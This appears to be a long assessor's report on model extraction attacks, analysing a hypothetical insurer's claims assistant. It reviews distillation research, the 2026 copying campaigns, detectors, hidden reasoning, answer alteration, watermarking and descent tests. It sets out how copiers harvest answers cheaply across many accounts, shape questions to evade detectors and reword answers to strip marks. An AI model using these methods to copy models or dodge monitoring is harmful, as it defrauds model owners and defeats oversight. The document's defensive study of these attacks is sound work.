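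The method copies how a model judges other models' answers. Developers use such judgements to compare and train models. The task also resembles deciding claims, since the target model reads a case and picks a verdict from a short list.

The group took questions from two public collections, Alpaca and GPT4All, and gathered answers to them from 25 language models. The target scored selected answers from 1 to 10. To get more from each query, the method picks answers that differ from earlier ones, that the surrogate scores with low confidence, or that expose a bias in the surrogate, such as a preference for longer text. If the target gave one answer 8 and another 5, the first should win a direct comparison, so the attacker can add that comparison to the training data without another query. Scores for four answers give six comparisons. The group found that these inferred comparisons matched the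 target's direct choices 88.7% of the time on average.

The surrogates were small, with one to two billion weights. These are the fidelity results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, on the GPT4All questions. The last column shows results for a simple method that trains on the answers to randomly chosen questions.

| Target | Same score | Score within one point | Same choice between two answers | Same choice, plain method |
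|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 82.9% |

The paper's abstract gives 73.3% as the best accuracy for scoring, but that counts any score within one point as correct. The best surrogate in the table gave the exact score only 54% of the time. It was much better at choosing between two answers, and for three of the four targets the plain method came within seven percentage points of the elaborate one, so an assessor shouldn't assume that only a sophisticated attacker could copy a model's behaviour.

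The number of queries was also small. Sun and colleagues treat about 2,000 queries as a normal number and about 300 as a low one. In their smallest test on GPT-5.4, which used 0.5% of the available questions, the surrogate scored within one point of the model about half the time and made the same choice in more than 70% of comparisons. Larger surrogates generally did better. Training an adapter worked about as well as changing all the weights, so the attacker can use the same low-compute method as the insurer.

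The group repeated the GPT-5.4 test with reasoning traces. On the Alpaca questions, the agreement of another surrogate, Llama-3.2-1B, rose from 73.6% to 86.2% on comparisons and from 38.8% to 65.1% on rankings of several answers, but only from 30.8% to 33.3% on exact scores. These gains are only a rough guide to how much traces help, because the target may judge differently when it reasons first. A third model, Qwen3-8B, also wrote the traces for the comparisons and rankings, so some of the improvement may come from that model.

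### What a copy of the claims assistant would cost

Suppose an attacker asks 60,000 questions, as many as there are decisions in the insurer's own training set, and the answers average 500 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens:

60,000 × 500 = 30 million tokens

30 × $10 = $300

The insurer doesn't charge policyholders for answers, so the attacker might not have to pay the $300. The main limits are accounts and time. At 20 questions a day, one account would need 3,000 days to ask 60,000 questions, and a hundred accounts would need 30. The assistant's 2,000 users ask that many in a day and a half, but extracting the last layer of weights would take at least 18 years of the same traffic.

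The estimate leaves out the cost of training. If a question and its answer together average 1,000 tokens, one pass over the data takes about 18 hours of processor time, calculated the same way as for the insurer's adapter. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $54. Few attackers get the settings right on the first attempt, and ten attempts of three passes each would cost about $1,600, more than five times as much as the answers.

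It also leaves out testing. To measure a fidelity *f* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the attacker needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *e*²

held-back questions. For a fidelity of 90% and a margin of two percentage points, *n* is 864.

It is harder to estimate the effect of gaps in the questions used to train the surrogate. If one claim in 2,000 involves subsidence under a listed building, 60,000 randomly chosen claims will include about 30 such cases, but a set of invented questions may include none. The assistant's answers also depend on internal passages and policy records that the surrogate doesn't have. The surrogate can learn some of the guidance from the answers, but what it learns goes out of date when the insurer changes a limit. A policyholder's account should also show how the assistant handles just one policy.

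A narrow copy would be much cheaper. A fraud ring interested only in water damage might need only 2,000 questions, the normal query budget in Sun and colleagues' experiments. That is $10 worth of answers, and ten accounts could collect them in ten days without any account asking more than an ordinary user does.

The insurer can replace these guesses with a measurement. Its engineers could collect 500, 2,000 and 8,000 answers through policyholder test accounts, train a surrogate on each set from the same public base model, and plot fidelity against the number of questions. They should measure agreement on wrongly paid claims separately, since those matter most to a fraud ring. If fidelity hardly rises above the base model's, the answers reveal little of what the adapter learned. If it rises steeply by 2,000 questions, a limit of 20 questions a day per account won't protect the adapter. The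 measured fidelity is a minimum, because a more skilled attacker could do better than the engineers.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Developers of leading models say copying already happens on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators, which Reuters saw (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

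| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Capabilities that Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer control, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Help in reaching the level of Mythos Preview, an advanced Claude model |

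DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning, which is the use that Sun and colleagues studied. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training favours the attempts that the grader scores highly. A developer can therefore benefit from Claude's judgement without copying any of its prose.

The Alibaba figures also show how ordinary each account can look. The letter describes almost 25,000 accounts active between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy claims handler could also reach.

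Other developers reported similar activity in February. Google described an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. It says other firms in the industry corroborated some of the findings. It published its conclusions without the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict them. OpenAI and Google have similar interests, but three separate reports make it unlikely that the activity is imaginary.

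The size of the campaigns is less certain, because an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says companies reselling access to Claude mixed copying with unrelated customer requests. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory of 8 September. The agencies accuse the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They recommend countermeasures, including subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

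### Dates that do not fit

The advisory lists 12 US models that DeepSeek allegedly copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train two models of its own, V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the models on the list did not exist yet:

| Model on the list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
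| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the 12 came out after R1, three of them after mid-2025, when the alleged copying ended. The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI release. They may refer to GPT-4o mini (July 2024) or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 (April 2025).

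Either the agencies' dates or their list must be wrong, because their own end date rules out GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant every version that DeepSeek released under the R1 and V3 names, including an updated R1 in May 2025 and several successors to V3 later that year. That would explain part of the discrepancy, but they describe R1 as released in early 2025.

DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the original R1. But R1 became famous for its long reasoning, which neither of those models was built to produce. OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model of late 2024, isn't on the list. The list is therefore weak evidence that copying explains R1's success, though it may describe what DeepSeek did afterwards.

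The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of copied data. That figure comes from the V3 technical report, so only data collected before December 2024 could have added to it. At $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, or less than 2% of the published figure. The objection makes sense only if the missing cost is what US companies spent developing the capabilities, rather than what DeepSeek paid for the answers.

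A similar argument about timing concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, and the agencies later repeated the claim. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts doubted Fable could have been the main source because it had come out so recently. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* said Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Fine-tuning on another model's answers can happen late in development and take only weeks, so the short interval doesn't rule out some copying, though it makes Fable a less plausible source of most of K3's ability.

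Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Claude's text was in the training data, but the text could have come from public web pages, and the name doesn't show which Claude model wrote it. Anthropic has said that some queries sent to Kimi models were routed to Claude, as The Tribune reports. When Moonshot's own service identifies itself as Claude, the answer might therefore have come from Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

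### How much of China's progress comes from copying

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are a poor measure of how much the copied answers improved the companies' models. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the two versions.

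Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation that NDTV published in November 2026 as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none quantified distillation's contribution.

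The volume of copied text doesn't settle the question either. Billions of copied tokens would be a small fraction of the trillions used to train leading models, but developers shape a model's final behaviour with much smaller sets. In one project that Reuters describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The Alibaba model is about the same size as the insurer's base model.

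Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" describes current practice better than "distillation" in its original technical sense. Developers collect text from a stronger model and use it alongside their other training data. This makes it hard to say what percentage of the result comes from copying, because the value of the text depends on the model that learns from it, so the same 5,000 answers would improve a weak base model much less than a strong one.

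The US government acknowledges that the copies have limits. Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that they do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models trail closed frontier models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Copying or better engineering could explain a shrinking gap. The evidence suggests that copying saves these companies time and money, but it doesn't establish that copying is the core of their work.

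### Whether it is theft

Reuters notes that distillation itself isn't illegal, and US officials accept that it has legitimate uses. The clearest complaint is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the accused companies allegedly used false accounts to get access.

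Copyright helps the developers less. US law protects works with human authors, so text that a model generates by itself has little or no protection.

Trade-secret law is more promising for them. It protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids others to obtain it by improper means such as deception, but it permits reverse engineering. An answer that any customer can buy is unlikely to count as a secret, but hidden reasoning might, and using a false account looks like deception. In a related case, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. The insurer might use the same argument against someone who copied its assistant through the website.

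Export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that foreign companies could face sanctions if they steal intellectual property.

When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered reporters' requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

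Critics also accuse US developers of hypocrisy, saying that they too trained on other people's work, including outputs from Moonshot's Kimi models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Authors and publishers have sued several of them over training data, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. This weakens the developers' moral case but doesn't entitle anyone to open false accounts.

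For the claims assistant, the assessor should check that the website's terms forbid automated querying and the use of answers to train other models. The insurer must also comply with its own suppliers' terms. Its handlers made the 60,000 decisions, but if the labelling contractor used a commercial model to label them, the adapter was partly distilled from that model, and the insurer needs to know whether the model's terms allowed this.

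## Detecting and discouraging large-scale copying

Terms of use give a provider grounds to complain about copying, but they do little to stop it. The provider can also look for suspicious questions, withhold or alter parts of the answers, hide a watermark in the text, and test a rival's model for signs of copying. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended detecting suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing information between companies.

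Researchers have usually tested each defence against a different attack, with different models and numbers of queries, so it has been hard to tell which defences work best. A benchmark from October 2026 applied the same tests to ten of them.

### Six ways of copying under the same conditions

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allowed each attacker 1,000 queries and let it see only the text of the answers. The targets had 70 and 72 billion weights, about the size of the claims assistant's model, and the surrogates had seven or eight billion.

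The simplest attack, SeqKD, takes questions from a fixed pool and trains the surrogate on the target's full answers. Real chatbot users wrote 80% of the pool, and the rest came from eleven public question collections. Model Leeching, the template-based attack from 2023, uses the same pool but keeps only the bare answer. LoRD, SODA and GAD also use the pool, but they have the surrogate answer each question as well and train it on the comparison between the two answers. QEDKS generates its own questions, and turned three starting questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups to the target's answers.

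| Attack | Average accuracy on six tests | Fidelity | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 18.8% |
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12.2% |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 56.3% |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 11.9% |

The fidelity score measures how closely the surrogate's answers match the target's on 3,000 open-ended prompts. An exact match scores 1, and unrelated texts score about 0. Model Leeching had nearly the highest accuracy but the lowest fidelity, because it discards the target's wording.

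The accuracy figures don't show how much the surrogates learned from their targets, because the benchmark doesn't report either surrogate's accuracy before training. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. If the surrogate had been learning to pass these tests from the answers, a hundred times as many should have raised its accuracy. It probably had most of this ability before it saw any answers.

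More queries also made some copies worse. At 10,000 queries, SeqKD's fidelity fell to 0.139 and nearly half of the four-word sequences in its output were repeats. The experiment used the same adapter settings at every query budget, so an attacker who adjusted the training could probably avoid this decline. Assessors therefore shouldn't assume that large-scale copying will fail because it uses more queries.

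The tests of defences have a related weakness. They used a different pair of models, on which SeqKD's fidelity was −0.019 even without a defence, so its answers resembled the target's no more than unrelated text would. QEDKS reached 0.142. SeqKD may have been trained too little. Under the published settings, it made one pass over 1,000 examples in groups of 32, or about 31 updates on a single processor, while QEDKS made about 125, each with a learning rate ten times as high. Because the SeqKD copy resembled the target so little to begin with, a defence's failure to make it worse is little evidence of whether the defence works.

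### Looking for copying in the questions

A single question meant to help copy a model usually looks harmless, so detectors examine questions in batches. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

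Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of incoming questions with past questions from honest users. An embedding model turns every question into a vector, as it does for a retrieval index. The detector then computes

*D* = mean *k*(*x*, *x′*) + mean *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *x′* are past questions, *y* and *y′* are incoming ones, and *k* is a similarity score that is near 1 for close vectors and near 0 for distant ones. If both sets cover the same mix of subjects, questions are as similar across the sets as within them, and *D* is about zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among past questions, 0.60 among incoming ones and 0.20 between the two sets. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.50, because the incoming questions cluster around something that honest users rarely ask about. To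 set the alarm threshold, the detector compares many pairs of honest batches and takes the value that only 5% of them exceed. It needs no examples of attacks.

The group tested it on 14 pairings of attack questions with normal questions, in batches of 1,500. It flagged 0.3% of honest batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the questions came from an attacker, 93.7% of batches when the share was a tenth, and 59.0% when it was a twentieth.

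Liu and colleagues included this detector in the benchmark, which shares two authors with the June paper. The results were much less even:

| Detector | QEDKS batches caught | SeqKD batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June detector (MMD) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

The benchmark used batches of only 50 questions, which may explain part of the difference. In the June tests, smaller batches badly hurt detection when the attacker's questions were a small share of the traffic. When they made up one tenth of it, the detector caught 93.6% of batches of 1,500 but only 4.8% of batches of 100. However, the benchmark's attack batches consisted entirely of the attacker's questions, and the detector in the June tests still caught nearly all attacks of that kind in the smaller batches. The content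 of the questions is a better explanation. The June attackers asked exam-style or medical questions or sent text derived from Wikipedia, while many of the honest users in the comparison submitted things like film reviews and news items. SeqKD mostly reused real users' prompts, which contain very little that a detector of this kind could pick up.

The benchmark also provides almost no evidence about false alarms, because it includes only four honest batches. A detector that flags none of them could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 50%.

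The claims assistant's 40,000 questions a day would fill about 27 batches of 1,500, so at the June paper's false-alarm rate, the insurer would see a false alarm about every 12 days. But a fraud ring that collected 2,000 answers through ten accounts in ten days would send 200 questions a day, or 0.5% of the traffic, which is a tenth of the smallest share the group tested. Checking accounts one at a time wouldn't help, because an account asking 20 questions a day would need 75 days to fill a batch.

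The past questions in the detector's reference set also have to be free of copying. When attack questions made up 5% of the reference set in Liu, Guo and Dong's test, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches and caught almost none of the batches in which 5% of the questions were attacks. An insurer that installs a detector while someone is already copying its assistant may train the detector to treat copying as normal.

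Copiers can also choose questions that resemble ordinary traffic. In one test, this reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the surrogate's agreement with the target from 78% to 70%.

Account records can show signs of copying that don't appear in the text of the questions. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for unusual ratios of usage to subscriptions, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and single accounts with as much traffic as a large company. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had synchronised timing and shared payment methods.

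### How many flagged accounts are really copying

Even an accurate detector makes mostly false accusations when copiers are rare. Suppose that 20 of a service's 100,000 accounts are copying, and that the detector flags 95% of copiers and 1% of honest accounts:

copiers flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19

honest accounts flagged: 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are right: 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

Automatically banning flagged accounts would cut off about 53 honest customers for every copier. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one in 5,300 honest accounts. The share of correct flags also depends on how common copying is. If 2,000 of the 100,000 accounts were copying, about two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct. An assessor who is told that a detector is "95% accurate" should ask for its false-alarm rate and an estimate of how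 many accounts are copying.

Anthropic says its latest system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that means one honest account in 1,000, the example would have 100 false accusations and 19 correct ones. If it means one honest request in 1,000, a customer who sends 600 requests a month has a 45% chance of at least one false flag that month, assuming errors are independent.

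A flag is more useful as a reason to look closer at an account. At 15 minutes each, one person could review the 1,019 flagged accounts in about seven working weeks. Grouping them by payment method, network address or time of sign-up would speed up the review. If the 20 copying accounts share a payment method, the detector will flag about 19 of them in one group, whereas a company with 20 honest accounts would have 0.2 flagged on average. But colleagues at an honest company may ask similar questions and trigger the detector together, so someone should still check a suspicious group before banning it.

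Companies can extend this idea by sharing information. The NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to correlate activity, because copiers spread their requests across all of them. Suppose a second provider runs an equally good detector on the 1,019 flagged customers. If its errors are unrelated to the first provider's, about 18 copiers and ten honest customers will remain flagged, so 64% of those flagged will be copiers. The benefit disappears if the second provider accepts the first one's list without checking it, and a customer whom one company wrongly suspects could then lose access everywhere. Companies should therefore share the evidence behind each flag. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities.

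### Withholding the reasoning

A provider can discourage copying without identifying the copiers by hiding or summarising the model's reasoning, which is the most valuable material for copying. Copiers may then ask the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, so the provider also has to block such requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods for detecting and discouraging copying reduced the data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune describes three parts: controls on how reasoning data moves between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for repeat offenders, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. According to The Straits Times, the reduction applies to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show how much less useful the remaining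 answers are. Anthropic can also count only the copying it recognises, so the true reduction is smaller if some copiers have learned to avoid its detectors.

Just Security argues that companies' technical defences haven't changed the incentives to copy and won't deter Chinese developers. Token prices support this view. At $10 per million tokens, a billion reasoning tokens cost $10,000. If defences cut the yield of usable tokens a hundredfold, the same billion would cost $1 million, which a large developer can afford. But copiers would also need a hundred times as many accounts, which would be harder to obtain and hide.

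Hiding a model's reasoning also disadvantages honest customers, who lose a way of checking how it reached an answer. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Hiding the claims assistant's reasoning would give partial protection at best, because the insurer has to tell policyholders why it refused a claim, and a copier can learn the rule from that explanation.

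### Altering the answers

Other defences leave the answer readable but try to make it poor training material. The benchmark calls these anti-distillation methods. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes how the software picks each token. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the copier's surrogate and estimates how much training on each possible token would harm it. If P(*i*) is the usual probability of token *i* and Δ(*i*) is the estimated harm, the software picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

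P(*i*) × exp(λΔ(*i*))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two near-synonyms have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second now has a weight of 0.66, so it becomes the more likely choice. A reader might not notice, but thousands of such choices are supposed to push a surrogate in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues tested ADS and two alternatives. DOGe retrains the model's last layer to produce answers that are harder to learn from, and Trace Rewriting rewords the complete answer before releasing it. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy, followed by its fidelity:

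| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6%; −0.019 | 56.8%; −0.044 | 56.6%; −0.042 | 57.3%; −0.024 |
| QEDKS | 63.3%; 0.142 | 59.8%; −0.074 | 63.8%; 0.180 | 62.6%; 0.090 |
| SODA | 57.7%; 0.043 | 58.3%; 0.041 | 57.5%; 0.043 | 57.1%; 0.037 |

ADS eliminated the QEDKS copy's fidelity and lowered its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while DOGe slightly improved the same copy. The group concludes that the effect depends on how an attack uses the answers. That may be right, but QEDKS was also the only one of the three attacks that had produced much of a copy to begin with.

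*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a system that aims to waste a copier's queries. For each subject, the system has 1,500 planted facts that are true but nearly useless, such as details of obsolete medical theories. Each fact leads to three others. The system gives every question a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once a session looks suspicious, the system adds to each answer a sentence that mentions one of the planted topics. A copier that takes its next question from the names in the last answer will then ask about those topics. In one medical test, more than 90% of the queries after detection were about planted topics.

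With 500 queries, the trap reduced the surrogate's average agreement with the target from 44.0% to 37.8%. None of 8,242 legitimate questions triggered it. However, those were exam questions, and the suspicion score rises as a session goes on, so long sessions are a harder test. When heavy but honest users asked long technical questions, 95% of their scores were no higher than 0.57, just below the alarm threshold of 0.6. The score also depends on the copier's total number of queries, which a real provider would have to guess.

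The trap barely affected copiers that used a fixed list of questions. When a copier split its queries across 20 sessions, agreement fell by only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 between runs. This is consistent with the benchmark, where defences worked best against QEDKS. Dai and Dong's main attacker and one of the medical attacks in the June detector paper both use the QEDKS approach. Yushun Dong co-wrote all three papers and the original QEDKS paper. The strongest evidence for these defences therefore comes largely from one research group and one style of attack.

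Adding random noise to a model's answers can even help someone copy it. In Dai and Dong's comparison, noise raised the copy's agreement with the original model on one financial test from 28.4% to 33.7%, while honest users' results got 2.1% worse.

### When the suspicion is wrong

*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the three agencies want a provider to alter answers only when it is highly confident that a request is malicious, and the provider would not tell the user. The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and cannot know it. In the example with 100,000 accounts, that would be 1,000 customers. Unlike banned customers, they would have no reason to complain, so the provider may never correct these mistakes or find out how often it makes them.

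Copiers are more likely to notice such countermeasures, since the NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect them. Secrecy also has a commercial cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after a backlash over silent downgrades in its Fable 5 model.

The insurer should not alter answers. With 2,000 users, a 1% false-alarm rate would give about 20 people unreliable information about their cover or someone else's. A policyholder might abandon a valid claim as a result, and the insurer could be liable. If it suspects copying, it can refuse the request openly, slow the account down or ask for proof of identity.

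### Hidden marks in the answers

A provenance signal is a hidden statistical mark in a model's outputs, meant to appear in any model trained on them. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step. The software adds 2 to the logits of the selected tokens, making them more likely but not certain to be chosen. A surrogate model trained on enough of this text may learn the same preferences.

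To test a suspect model, the owner has it write *T* tokens and counts how many, *g*, belong to the selected quarter. Chance alone would give about *T*/4, and

*z* = (*g* − *T*/4) / √(3*T*/16)

measures the excess. For 10,000 tokens, chance gives 2,500, so a count of 2,600 gives a *z* of 2.3. An unmarked model should reach that about once in 100 tests, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.01.

Liu and colleagues tested this design, which they call Radioactivity, on surrogates trained on marked answers and on otherwise identical ones trained on unmarked answers. A working test would give low p-values only in the last column:

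| Attack | p-value, unmarked answers | p-value, marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The test gave practically the same result for the marked and unmarked QEDKS copies, so it would have flagged a model that was never exposed to the mark. An owner who tested only the marked copy would have reported odds of about 40 million to one against coincidence. One possible cause is repeated phrasing. The formula treats every token as separate evidence, so it counts the same coincidence again each time a model reuses a phrase.

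Two other marking methods did no better. ADFP left no meaningful signal in any surrogate. GINSEW gave readings of around 10⁻²⁰ or less, and for SODA the marked copy scored lower than the unmarked one.

The group also reworded the marked answers before training, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into French and back. For Radioactivity, the p-value rose from 0.309 to 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation, closer to the unmarked copy's 0.901. The mark wasn't statistically significant even before rewording, so a copier had little reason to remove it. Rewording also reduced the copy's fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173 after paraphrasing and 0.088 after translation, and translation cut its accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

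Marks did little to weaken the surrogates, and they can make answers worse for honest users. Dai and Dong tested a different marking method, which made those users' results 4.8% worse, more than any other defence in their comparison.

### Testing a suspect model for descent

A descent test looks for inherited behaviour and needs no mark. DuFFin, the method in the benchmark, asks the target and the suspect the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they choose the same option. Liu and colleagues used 508 questions on three copies and four models that they had not trained on the target's answers:

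| Model | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a copy) | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (not a copy) | 54.7% |
| QEDKS copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (not a copy) | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (the untrained surrogate) | 27.8% |
| SODA copy | 25.4% |
| SeqKD copy | 25.2% |

The copy scored higher in only two of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with another model, whereas chance would give about six. The highest-scoring model was a smaller one from the target's developer, probably trained on similar data.

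The untrained surrogate provides a fairer comparison. QEDKS raised its agreement from 27.8% to 46.7%, a clear sign that something passed from the target to the copy. SeqKD and SODA lowered it slightly, which again suggests that those copies learned very little. But an accuser rarely has the suspect model as it was before the alleged copying. The accuser can test the public base model if the suspect started from one, but has no baseline if a rival trained its model from scratch.

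A dishonest accuser could also manufacture a match by searching for questions on which two models already agree and presenting only those. Liu and colleagues cite research on such false ownership claims and on ways of reproducing another developer's mark. In a credible test, the accuser would deposit the questions, the secret key and the pass mark with a third party before seeing the suspect's answers. The third party would then run the same test on several unrelated models. This comparison matters because the p-value alone was badly wrong for the unmarked QEDKS copy.

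Even a sound match shows only that two models behave alike. The suspect model may have learned the behaviour from the target's answers on public web pages. Account records can provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic, for example, saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. Such records can show who asked the questions, but not whether anyone trained a model on the answers. A strong case would combine account records, a controlled test of the model and the accused company's own training files, which usually only a court can obtain.

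None of the public accusations has met that standard. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Marks and descent tests would do little for the insurer, because a fraud ring would keep its surrogate private. The insurer would do better to limit how many questions each policyholder can ask, verify new accounts and look for groups of accounts that share details. To test these controls, the assessor can have engineers collect 2,000 answers through ten policyholder accounts over ten days, using reworded versions of real customers' questions. The staff who watch the traffic should not be warned. If nobody notices, a fraud ring could probably collect as many answers without being caught.

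## Testing whether a fine-tuned model repeats its training data

Someone who collects thousands of answers from the claims assistant may obtain parts of the 60,000 claim decisions used to train the adapter, as well as a copy of the assistant's behaviour. A model has memorised a record if a suitable prompt makes it reproduce the record exactly or almost exactly. Answers can also leak passages that the application looks up for each question, but these come from the retrieval index and need a separate test.

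### Why models memorise some records

A model can often predict the next token of a training record from a general rule, for example that a refusal letter goes on to name a policy clause. No rule predicts a claimant's phone number, so the model can learn to predict it only by storing it. Every extra copy of the record pushes the weights further toward reproducing the number. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) found that models repeat phone numbers more readily the more often they occur in the training data, and that larger models repeat more of their training text.

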